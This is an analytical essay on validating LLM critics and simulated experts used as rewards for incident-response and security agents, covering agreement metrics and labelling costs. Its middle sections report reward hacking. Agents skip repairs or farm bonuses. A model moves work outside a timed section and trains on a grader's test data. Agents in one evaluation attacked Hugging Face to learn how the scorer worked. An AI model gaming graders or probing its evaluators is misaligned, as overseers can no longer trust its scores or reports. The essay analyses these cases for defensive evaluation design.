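*Teaching an AI to be on-call* (2026) describes Incident Commander, the incident-response environment with three engineers as critics. The junior engineer favours broad investigation, the senior engineer, who is the default, favours an investigation that follows a hypothesis and leads to a timely repair, and the principal engineer favours speed. According to the project description, these reviewers critique every action and become progressively stricter. However, the main training run left their scores out of the reward, so it provides no evidence about the reviewers or about moving from one to the next. A published design, even one with training charts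 beside it, does not show that anyone trained an agent with that design.

The charts also support less than the developers claim. They divided 381 scenarios equally among three separate runs, and each run made 180 attempts at its 127 scenarios. If a run took its scenarios in turn, it would reach 53 of them twice and the other 74 only once. The developers report that reward rose by 0.30 to 1.05 between the first and last visits in four categories, but each category contains a single scenario, so each gain compares one attempt with another. In two larger categories, with 34 and 20 scenarios, average reward fell by 0.97 and 1.14. In another category of 20 scenarios, it didn't change at all. The developers say the agent had already solved these scenarios, but the average reward was −4.49, and the calculation gives a change of exactly zero when the first visit is also the last.

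They also point out that the policy's divergence from its reference model fell by 51% to 66% in the three runs, which they interpret as convergence on a strategy. If the reference is the untrained model, as it usually is, the policy ended closer to its starting point than it had been in the early updates.

### Rising reward with fewer repairs

Before the main run, the same developers trained agents on smaller sets of scenarios. Their first agent, a small neural network, had a 100% success rate on three scenarios. In every test episode it searched the logs six times and then submitted an incident report, but it never made the repair that the scenario specified. The reward didn't require the repair, so the success rate didn't show that the agent could make it. The developers say the agent memorised a policy that worked under an easy rubric, and they made the later rubrics harder.

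They then trained on 11 scenarios with three critics in turn:

| Critic | Episodes | Mean reward | Mean grade | Incidents repaired | Root cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 99 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 100% | 36% |
| Models run through Ollama and Bedrock | 36 | 1.32 | 0.63 | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 36 | 1.78 | 0.57 | 44% | 36% |

Mean reward rose by about half from the first run to the last, while the share of incidents repaired fell by more than half. *Teaching an AI to be on-call* presents this as progress, arguing that the later agents were rewarded for holding back from a repair when their investigation was incomplete. Holding back can be right, since a wrong repair may make an outage worse. But if the extra caution had led to better investigations, the agents should have found the root cause more often. That rate stayed at 36%, and the mean grade fell.

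The critics may not have caused the change. The agent in the first run seems to have followed fixed rules and always chosen the same blunt repair, whereas the later agents were language models. The last two runs are easier to compare, but with 36 episodes each, the fall from 69% to 44% amounts to nine fewer repaired incidents. It is also unclear from the project description whether the critic's score counted towards the reward. If it did, the higher reward may mean only that the last critic scored more leniently. The developers could check this by having one critic rescore the stored episodes from both runs.

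### Falling reward with more progress

A project by two Stanford University students had the opposite result. They trained an attacking agent and a defending agent against each other in an isolated network of four deliberately vulnerable machines. Both agents used Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and a smaller policy chose which machine and type of tool to use. The students measured the attacker by the furthest stage it reached in an episode, from reconnaissance through stolen credentials and user-level access to full control of a machine. A program detected the last two stages by looking for secret text that the attacker could obtain only by gaining that access.

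The trained attacker stole credentials in 71% of episodes, compared with 5% for the same model without training. It gained user-level access in 21%, compared with 2%, and full control once, which the untrained model never did. Yet its mean reward was lower than the untrained model's. The untrained attacker mostly gathered information, which was safe and earned a reward near zero, while the trained one attempted harder steps and was penalized when they failed. In an invented example, an attacker that loses 1 point in each of nine attempts and earns 8 in the tenth averages −0.1, which is lower than the average for an attacker that does nothing useful and earns 0.02 every time.

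The second defect of mean reward in this project was that each agent's reward depended on its opponent. When the defender is improving, a constant reward for the attacker can mean that the attacker is improving too. The students' remedy was to judge progress by stages whose definition did not change. A critic that becomes stricter creates the same ambiguity, and the same remedy would work there.

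The students' reward included a working example of potential-based shaping, in which a language-model critic estimated how close the network was to an agent's objective without seeing the command that produced that state. The students also added bonuses outside this scheme, and the attacker exploited them. When the bonus for valid commands was large, it repeated harmless scans to collect it. When the students gave a one-time bonus for stealing credentials, it stole them and stopped. It went on to full control only after they removed that bonus, although the final reward still gave some credit for intermediate stages, on a scale from 0.5 for credentials to 8 for full control.

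The students kept a small bonus for commands that ran correctly, because the model began producing malformed commands when positive rewards were too rare.

The students ran each configuration once, for relatively few updates, and repeatedly adjusted the reward, so they can't separate the effect of removing a bonus from the effects of their other changes or chance. Their account is still good evidence that a trained agent may stop at an intermediate goal that earns reward.

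### Why one environment moved from outcomes to stages

Hugging Face's *DIPG Safety Environment (DIPGSafetyEnv)* documents a reward that its developers revised twice. The agent answers clinical questions about diffuse intrinsic pontine glioma (DIPG), a fatal brain tumour in children. It may use only the text it receives. It should report conflicts between sources and decline to answer when the text is insufficient.

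The first version of the reward scored the final answer by checking for keywords that indicated a conflict or a refusal to answer, and by penalising invented facts. An agent could earn this reward by writing the right keyword for the wrong reason, so the second version required the agent to quote the passage that supported its answer, with a large penalty if the quotation did not appear in the text.

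In early experiments with the second version, the agent had to put its analysis, proof and final answer in separate marked sections, but it often left out the markers, so the environment could not read its answers. In the third version, the environment gives −10 for a wrongly formatted answer and +10 for a correctly formatted one, and it scores the content only if the format is correct.

This reward shifts its emphasis during training even though its rules stay the same. Suppose two answers in a group of four have the wrong format and score −10, while the other two get +10 for format plus 1 and 3 points for content, for totals of 11 and 13. GRPO's advantages are about −1.00, −1.00, +0.91 and +1.09, so training mostly teaches the format and hardly distinguishes the two correctly formatted answers. Once all four answers have the right format, the +10 cancels out. If two then score 11 and two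 score 13, the advantages are −1 and +1, and training teaches only the content. Nobody has to decide when to move the agent to the next stage, and a later stage never reverses an earlier lesson. The auditor and the CISO could be combined in the same way, by scoring the CISO's preferences only for attempts that meet the auditor's minimum requirements.

The agent learns nothing from a strict gate until it sometimes gets the format right. The quotation requirement can also be met by a sentence that appears in the text but doesn't support the answer. Hugging Face calls the third version the most robust so far, but its documentation has no training results that compare the three.

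### Agents that look for the scorer

Developers' reports also describe models that exploit automatic graders. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two cases. In one, the model had to make a training program run faster, and it moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the measured time fell without any real improvement. In the other, it found the data that the grader would use to test a forecasting model and trained the forecaster on them. Both cases occurred in evaluations, not in training, and neither involved persuading a critic, but they concern the programmatic checks that a security environment would use to limit a critic's errors. Such checks are dependable only if the agent can't access their test data or choose what they measure.

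*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 report with the evaluation organisation METR on OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Greenblatt writes that the reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. A developer who hides a critic's rubric from an agent with network access therefore can't assume that the rubric will stay hidden.

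## Comparisons with human experts, and how to validate each standard

Security experts often disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgements, which makes it harder to check a simulated auditor against real ones. A developer therefore has to measure how consistent the experts are before counting the simulated auditor's disagreement with them as an error.

### How far security experts agree

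The best evidence concerns severity ratings. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10 with a formula based on the answers to eight questions, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four vulnerabilities each. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code on a web page that runs when a victim opens the page, and 58% said that this attack needs an action by the user. Another CVSS question, called scope, is whether a vulnerability affects anything beyond the component that contains it. The answers split about 60 to 40 for all five vulnerabilities studied. Two raters drawn at random from such a split agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 50% if each answered by coin toss.

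Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had called contentious, so their study probably overstates ordinary disagreement. But they also cite an earlier study by Holm and Afridi that drew most of its vulnerabilities at random. In that study, 38% of ratings still differed in severity from those in the main US database.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed, 27 of them upwards and 24 downwards. This was mostly noise, because if the group's standard had drifted, most of the changes would have gone in the same direction. A developer who relies on a single expert can't tell whether changes in the ratings are noise or drift.

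More years of experience with CVSS did not make the ratings more accurate, but consulting the official documentation while rating did. About 30% of the participants had never read it. This suggests that having experts consult a clear written standard while rating may improve their labels more than hiring more senior people.

These studies cover the severity of faults, while a simulated auditor mostly has to decide whether a repair is acceptable. That decision also depends on how much risk and disruption an organisation tolerates, so experts from different organisations may disagree about a repair even when they give the original fault the same severity rating.

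### How people's standards move

People also revise their criteria while they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), by Shankar and colleagues, describes nine developers who graded a language model's attempts to extract names from social-media posts. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

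Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and doubt that more time would eliminate it, because the criteria changed in response to the model's outputs. For a simulated auditor, new criteria and relaxed criteria need different responses. A new criterion may reflect a fault nobody had foreseen, and the developer should add it and regrade the old attempts. A relaxed criterion may mean the experts have got used to the agent's usual faults.

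An improving agent also affects its graders because its failures become rarer. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed that people who sort items one at a time, without feedback on whether they were right, widen a category as its members become rarer. An expert who now sees few exposed passwords might start to count an untidy log message as a security failure. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a small effect of the same kind for judgements of mental illness.

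Searches for rare targets often show the opposite effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which observers became less willing to report a target as targets became rarer. Miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% or more. Feedback appears to explain much of the difference. Observers who are told after each item whether they were right learn that most items are harmless and report fewer targets. Without feedback, they tend to widen the category or keep the same threshold. Expertise does not prevent these shifts. Caruso and colleagues cite *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, in which feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to report rare cancerous cells. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were readier to diagnose a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were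 readier when fractures were rare.

None of these experiments involved security experts reading an agent's commands, so the size and even the direction of the effect are uncertain for that task. It is easy, though, to keep the share of flawed attempts about the same in each labelling session, so that rarity can't shift the experts' threshold. When the current agent makes few mistakes, the developer can mix in older attempts with known faults. The order should be random because what people have just seen affects what they report next, as *How one block of trials influences the next* discusses.

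Examination boards have long had this problem with essay markers. They commonly slip scripts with agreed marks into each marker's pile without identifying them, or have markers rescore scripts from an earlier year. Some also estimate each marker's severity statistically. In a simple version of the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing,

log-odds that expert j accepts attempt i = quality of i − severity of j

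An attempt with quality 1 has a 73% chance of being accepted by an expert with severity 0 and a 27% chance with an expert of severity 2. An expert whose estimated severity rises from month to month is drifting. The model assumes that all experts would rank the attempts in the same order, apart from noise. If it fits the combined judgments of auditors and CISOs well, the two groups differ mainly in strictness, while a poor fit means they probably use different criteria.

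### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of attempts on which critic and expert give the same verdict, but it can mislead. If experts accept 90% of attempts, a critic that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they rated independently and each kept its own overall pass rate. For the critic that passes everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0, compared with 1 for perfect agreement.

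Macro-F1 treats passes and failures as equally important, however common each is. For one verdict, such as "pass",

F1 = 2 × attempts that both pass / (attempts the critic passes + attempts the experts pass)

Macro-F1 is the average of this figure and the corresponding figure for "fail", often multiplied by 100.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel of critics behind their exploitation rate against labels from medical and science experts, who had marked individual criteria as met or not met about 3,200 times in each subject. The three panel members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training critic, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 76.3 and 74.5.

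Whether a score of 80 is low depends on how well the experts agree with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues place the panel within the range of agreement between human graders on two professional benchmarks, HealthBench and PRBench. Those benchmarks use different questions and answers, so this doesn't show that the panel matches a typical expert on the ones it was scored on. The experts also graded answers by older GPT-4 models, not by the policies in the training experiments, so the check can't detect tricks that those policies developed during training.

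The weak critic scored only four to six points below the strong one, although training showed a much larger difference between them. On a different set of answers, panel members agreed with the majority of the other members on 95% to 97% of criteria. Critics can agree with one another much more closely than they agree with people.

### Equal agreement and different pass rates

Suppose human experts accept 100 of the 200 episodes in an anchor set. A lenient critic passes 90 of the accepted episodes and 40 of the rejected ones, while a strict critic passes 60 and 10.

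| | Lenient critic | Strict critic |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among 100 accepted episodes | 90 | 60 |
| Passes among 100 rejected episodes | 40 | 10 |
| Agreement with the experts | 75% | 75% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 74.4 | 74.4 |
| Overall pass rate | 65% | 35% |

The lenient critic agrees with the experts on 90 acceptances and 60 rejections, and the strict one on 60 acceptances and 90 rejections. Chance agreement is 50% for both, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. All three measures of agreement are the same for both critics, but replacing the lenient critic with the strict one lowers the pass rate from 65% to 35% with no change in the agent. A curriculum that promotes the agent at a 60% pass rate would promote it under the lenient critic but not the strict one.

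A developer can recover the true acceptance rate from either critic. The true-positive rate is the share of accepted episodes that the critic passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of rejected episodes that it passes. Solving the earlier equation for the measured success rate gives

true rate = (pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For the lenient critic this is (0.65 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40) = 50%, and for the strict critic it is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 50%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

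Reporting the two rates is also better than reporting kappa alone, because kappa depends on how good the agent is. Suppose the agent improves until experts accept 90% of its episodes, and both critics keep the same true-positive and false-positive rates. Kappa falls from 0.5 to 0.41 for the lenient critic and from 0.5 to 0.20 for the strict critic, even though neither has become worse at judging the episodes experts accept or the ones they reject.

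### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the critic's error rates are the same on new episodes as on the anchor set, but training can change them. Suppose the agent learns a trick that raises the lenient critic's false-positive rate from 40% to 70%, while experts still accept half its episodes. The pass rate rises to 80%, and the correction with the old rates gives (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 80%. The chart then shows a gain of 30 percentage points, although the experts' acceptance rate hasn't changed. Harder tasks can also change the error rates, even if the agent has found no trick.

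Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that the old error rates can't be right. For example, it gives −20% if the lenient critic passes only 30% of a large new batch.

The correction is also unreliable when the critic barely distinguishes good episodes from bad ones. If the critic passes 55% of good episodes and 50% of bad ones, the denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the overall pass rate becomes an error of 20 points in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero.

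Even with stable error rates, the corrected estimate is less precise than it looks. Each error rate comes from only 100 anchor episodes, and this alone gives the lenient critic's corrected rate a 95% confidence interval of about ±11 percentage points, however many new episodes the critic scores. Having experts label 200 new episodes would give about ±7 points and wouldn't depend on old error rates. The correction saves money only if the developer reuses the anchor labels at many checkpoints, and by the later checkpoints the agent has had more time to learn the critic's errors.

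The corrected figure describes the whole batch and doesn't change the reward for individual episodes, so the agent still earns full reward for every bad episode that the critic passes.

The anchor set also needs labels from people who hold each simulated role. If auditors accepted the 100 episodes but real CISOs would accept only 70 of them, the strict critic's 35% pass rate might be right for a CISO.

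### Tests of whether a model can replace an annotator

Agreement scores have no natural pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual people instead. The test needs at least three annotators to label the same 50 to 100 items.

Suppose three auditors label 100 attempts. The procedure sets auditor A aside and checks, for each attempt, whether the model or auditor A agrees more with the other two. A tie counts for both. If the model does at least as well as auditor A on 88 attempts, and auditor A does at least as well as the model on 85, the two rates are 0.88 and 0.85. The model beats auditor A if its rate is significantly higher than auditor A's rate minus a small allowance, which reflects the higher cost of human labels. The procedure then repeats the comparison for auditors B and C, correcting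 for multiple tests. The model may replace a human auditor if it beats at least half of the auditors.

Busy security experts may not all be able to label the same attempts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) needs several labels per item, but they don't have to come from the same people each time. The test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement in the mixed group with agreement among the humans, using Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance.

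By default, the model may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement in the mixed group may fall by 0.04, to 0.56. The model passes if the drop stays within the allowed margin in at least about 95% of the resamples.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets. With a standard step-by-step reasoning prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. With the best of up to five prompting methods, they passed in 95. Results varied widely by task. On a dataset about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, and replacing one human label with the best model's reduced it to 0.61. On MultiPref, where people compare answers from language models, human agreement was only 0.28, and replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 0.33.

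One image dataset also had known correct answers, which made it possible to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Around 100 items were often enough. But when human agreement was below 0.1, even a model that answered at random could pass, because the allowed loss grows with human disagreement. A pass at that level therefore doesn't show that a critic has learned the experts' standard. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

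When a test pools different kinds of experts, a model can pass by following the majority. For example, if a developer pools the labels of ten auditors and three CISOs, a critic that ignores the CISOs' priorities may still pass. Omar and colleagues suggest testing against each group separately, which suits simulated roles well. Passing a fixed test like this still doesn't show that a critic is safe to train against.

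### Setting a standard for each role

A developer who wants to use a simulated auditor, penetration tester and CISO should first find at least three people who hold each role. Each group judges 20 or 30 pilot episodes before it writes its criteria, because people discover some of their criteria only by grading. The group then discusses its disagreements, writes down the standard with examples, and freezes it. It should take particular care to define contentious terms such as "minimal repair", for example by deciding whether a repair that restarts the payment service counts as minimal.

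The experts next label the anchor set without seeing the critic's score, the simulated reviewer's name or the agent's stage of training. For each chosen step, an expert should read the transcript only up to that command and judge whether it was reasonable, so that the episode's outcome can't influence the label. After labeling the steps, the expert reads the whole episode and decides whether to accept the result. About one episode in ten should appear twice, weeks apart, to measure how consistent each expert is.

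The anchor set should contain successful repairs, ordinary failures, subtle failures and known tricks. It should also include pairs of attempts that the roles should rank differently, such as a thorough investigation with many commands and a short, minimal repair. Programs can label planted faults, as the tests on known vulnerabilities do, so the experts can spend their time judging thoroughness and proportion. These episodes must stay out of the critic's training and prompts, unlike the ranked anchors used to train DynamicRubric's generator.

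### Comparing level and order

Every simulated reviewer then scores the whole anchor set, twice if possible. The developer repeats this whenever the rubric, the prompt or the underlying model changes. For each role, the developer reports the true-positive and false-positive rates, measured against the judgments of that role's own experts.

A developer can't tell from the level alone whether the new critic is stricter or has different criteria. In the 200-episode example, if only strictness changed, the lenient critic must also have passed all 70 episodes that the strict critic passed, but the totals allow it to have failed as many as 20 of them. With graded scores, the developer can count the pairs of episodes that the two critics rank in opposite orders. Only reversals beyond the number found between two runs of the same critic are evidence of new criteria.

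The same comparison between human auditors and human CISOs shows what the critics should do:

| | The critics rank episodes alike | The critics reverse some pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **The experts in both roles rank episodes alike** | The roles differ in strictness, as intended | The critic has added criteria that the experts don't share |
| **The experts in the two roles reverse some pairs** | The critic has missed a real difference in criteria | The roles differ in criteria, provided the critics reverse the same pairs |

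This test also shows whether the persona has any effect. If the simulated auditor and CISO produce the same ranking while real auditors and CISOs produce different ones, the job title has at most changed how harshly the critic scores.

### Fresh attempts, outside checks and stopping rules

An anchor set becomes outdated as the agent's behaviour changes, so experts should label perhaps 100 new attempts from the current policy at each checkpoint. The developer should choose these attempts at random so that the error rates are unbiased. A second, smaller sample of the highest-scoring attempts is more likely to contain tricks, but it isn't representative, so the developer should exclude it from the error rates.

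The developer also needs an evaluator that isn't used in training, preferably a critic from another company, along with programmatic checks on faults and running services. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, made a similar separation when they trained simulated students. In one setting, they calibrated a language-model critic on the records of three real students for each type of behaviour and kept the records of about 100 other students for the final evaluation. If a developer keeps adjusting the reward until the outside evaluator's score rises, that evaluator becomes part of the training process.

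The developer should set the stopping rules before training, since a rising reward makes it tempting to explain away a bad result. For example, training could pause if:

- experts reject more than 20% of the fresh attempts that the critic passes
- the critic's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by less than 40 percentage points
- reward rises at two successive checkpoints while success on the programmatic checks falls
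- the experts' agreement with one another falls below 0.2.

These thresholds are illustrative and should depend on how much harm a bad repair could do. They should also account for repeated testing. If a harmless run has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm at each of ten independent checks, it has a 40% chance of triggering at least one. Requiring a second sample to confirm an alarm avoids most unnecessary pauses.

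### How many labels, and at what cost

The table gives 95% confidence intervals for a measured rate. The last column gives the highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence, if the experts find no errors.

| Labelled attempts | Measured rate of 50% | Measured rate of 90% | No errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37–63% | 79–96% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 40–60% | 83–94% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 43–57% | 85–93% | 1.5% |
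| 400 | 45–55% | 87–93% | 0.7% |

The count for each rate includes only the attempts relevant to it, so an anchor set of 200 episodes, half of them accepted, measures the true-positive rate on only 100. The last column matters most for reward hacking. A developer who finds no tricks among 100 passed attempts still can't rule out a trick that occurs in 2% of all passed attempts, and GRPO could make that trick common.

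The intervals also assume independent attempts. If the agent makes eight attempts at each of 25 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 attempts contain about as much information as 65 independent ones. It's better to label one or two attempts at each of many scenarios.

The experts' time is the main cost. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, the median CVSS rating at work took five minutes. An episode of up to 16 commands might take ten. If nine experts, three from each of three roles, each labelled 200 anchor episodes, they would make 1,800 judgements, which would take 300 hours. At each checkpoint, three experts from the current reviewer's role would also label 100 fresh attempts, which would take another 50 hours. With five checkpoints, the total is 550 hours, or $82,500 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour. This excludes the step labels, which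 the developer could limit to about 50 episodes. The sessions should be short, because several experts in the pilot for the CVSS survey felt depleted after rating ten vulnerabilities in about 40 minutes.

A smaller project could halve the expert time to 275 hours by using 100 anchor episodes and having one expert label most of the fresh attempts, with two more experts labeling a quarter of them. This would still meet the usual requirement of the replacement tests, but it would miss smaller differences between the roles. Using one simulated expert instead of three would save even more time. A developer without the resources to validate three standards has a good reason to train on fewer.

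### When the experts disagree

One objection is that experts disagree too much to serve as a standard. If professionals split 60 to 40 on a basic question about a vulnerability, a critic that disagrees with one of them may not be wrong. Their disagreement might even seem a reason to prefer a critic that at least applies its rubric consistently.

But a consistent critic can be consistently wrong, which makes its errors easier to exploit. Some human disagreement is also noise, which combining several verdicts reduces. If auditors independently give the typical auditor's verdict 80% of the time, the majority of three gives it 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. Better definitions help too, since some of the disagreement over CVSS concerned cases that the official guidance already covers.

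When experts disagree for good reasons, a developer should model the disagreement rather than average it out. The developer can do this by training or calibrating the critic to predict what share of experts would accept an attempt. Suppose nine out of ten CISOs would accept one repair and six out of ten would accept another. A majority vote would pass both, giving the agent no reason to prefer the first, but rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would preserve the difference. For studies that need the full range of opinions, Omar and colleagues also offer a version of their test that a model fails if its labels are much more uniform than the human ones.

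Keeping the groups separate also makes it clear that the developer has to choose how to combine their labels. Suppose 90% of auditors and 30% of CISOs would accept repair A, while 60% of each group would accept repair B. If the reward is the average of the two groups' rates, both repairs score 60%. If it is the lower of the two rates, A scores 30% and B scores 60%. Neither rule is correct in general, but a developer who averages the labels at the start has chosen the first rule without noticing.

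Modelling disagreement is useful only if the experts' answers depend on the attempt. On the scope question in CVSS, the experts split about 60 to 40 on every vulnerability. A critic that predicted 0.6 each time would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless as a reward because every attempt would receive the same score. The developer should rewrite such a criterion until experts can tell attempts apart, replace it with a programmatic check, or leave it out of the reward.
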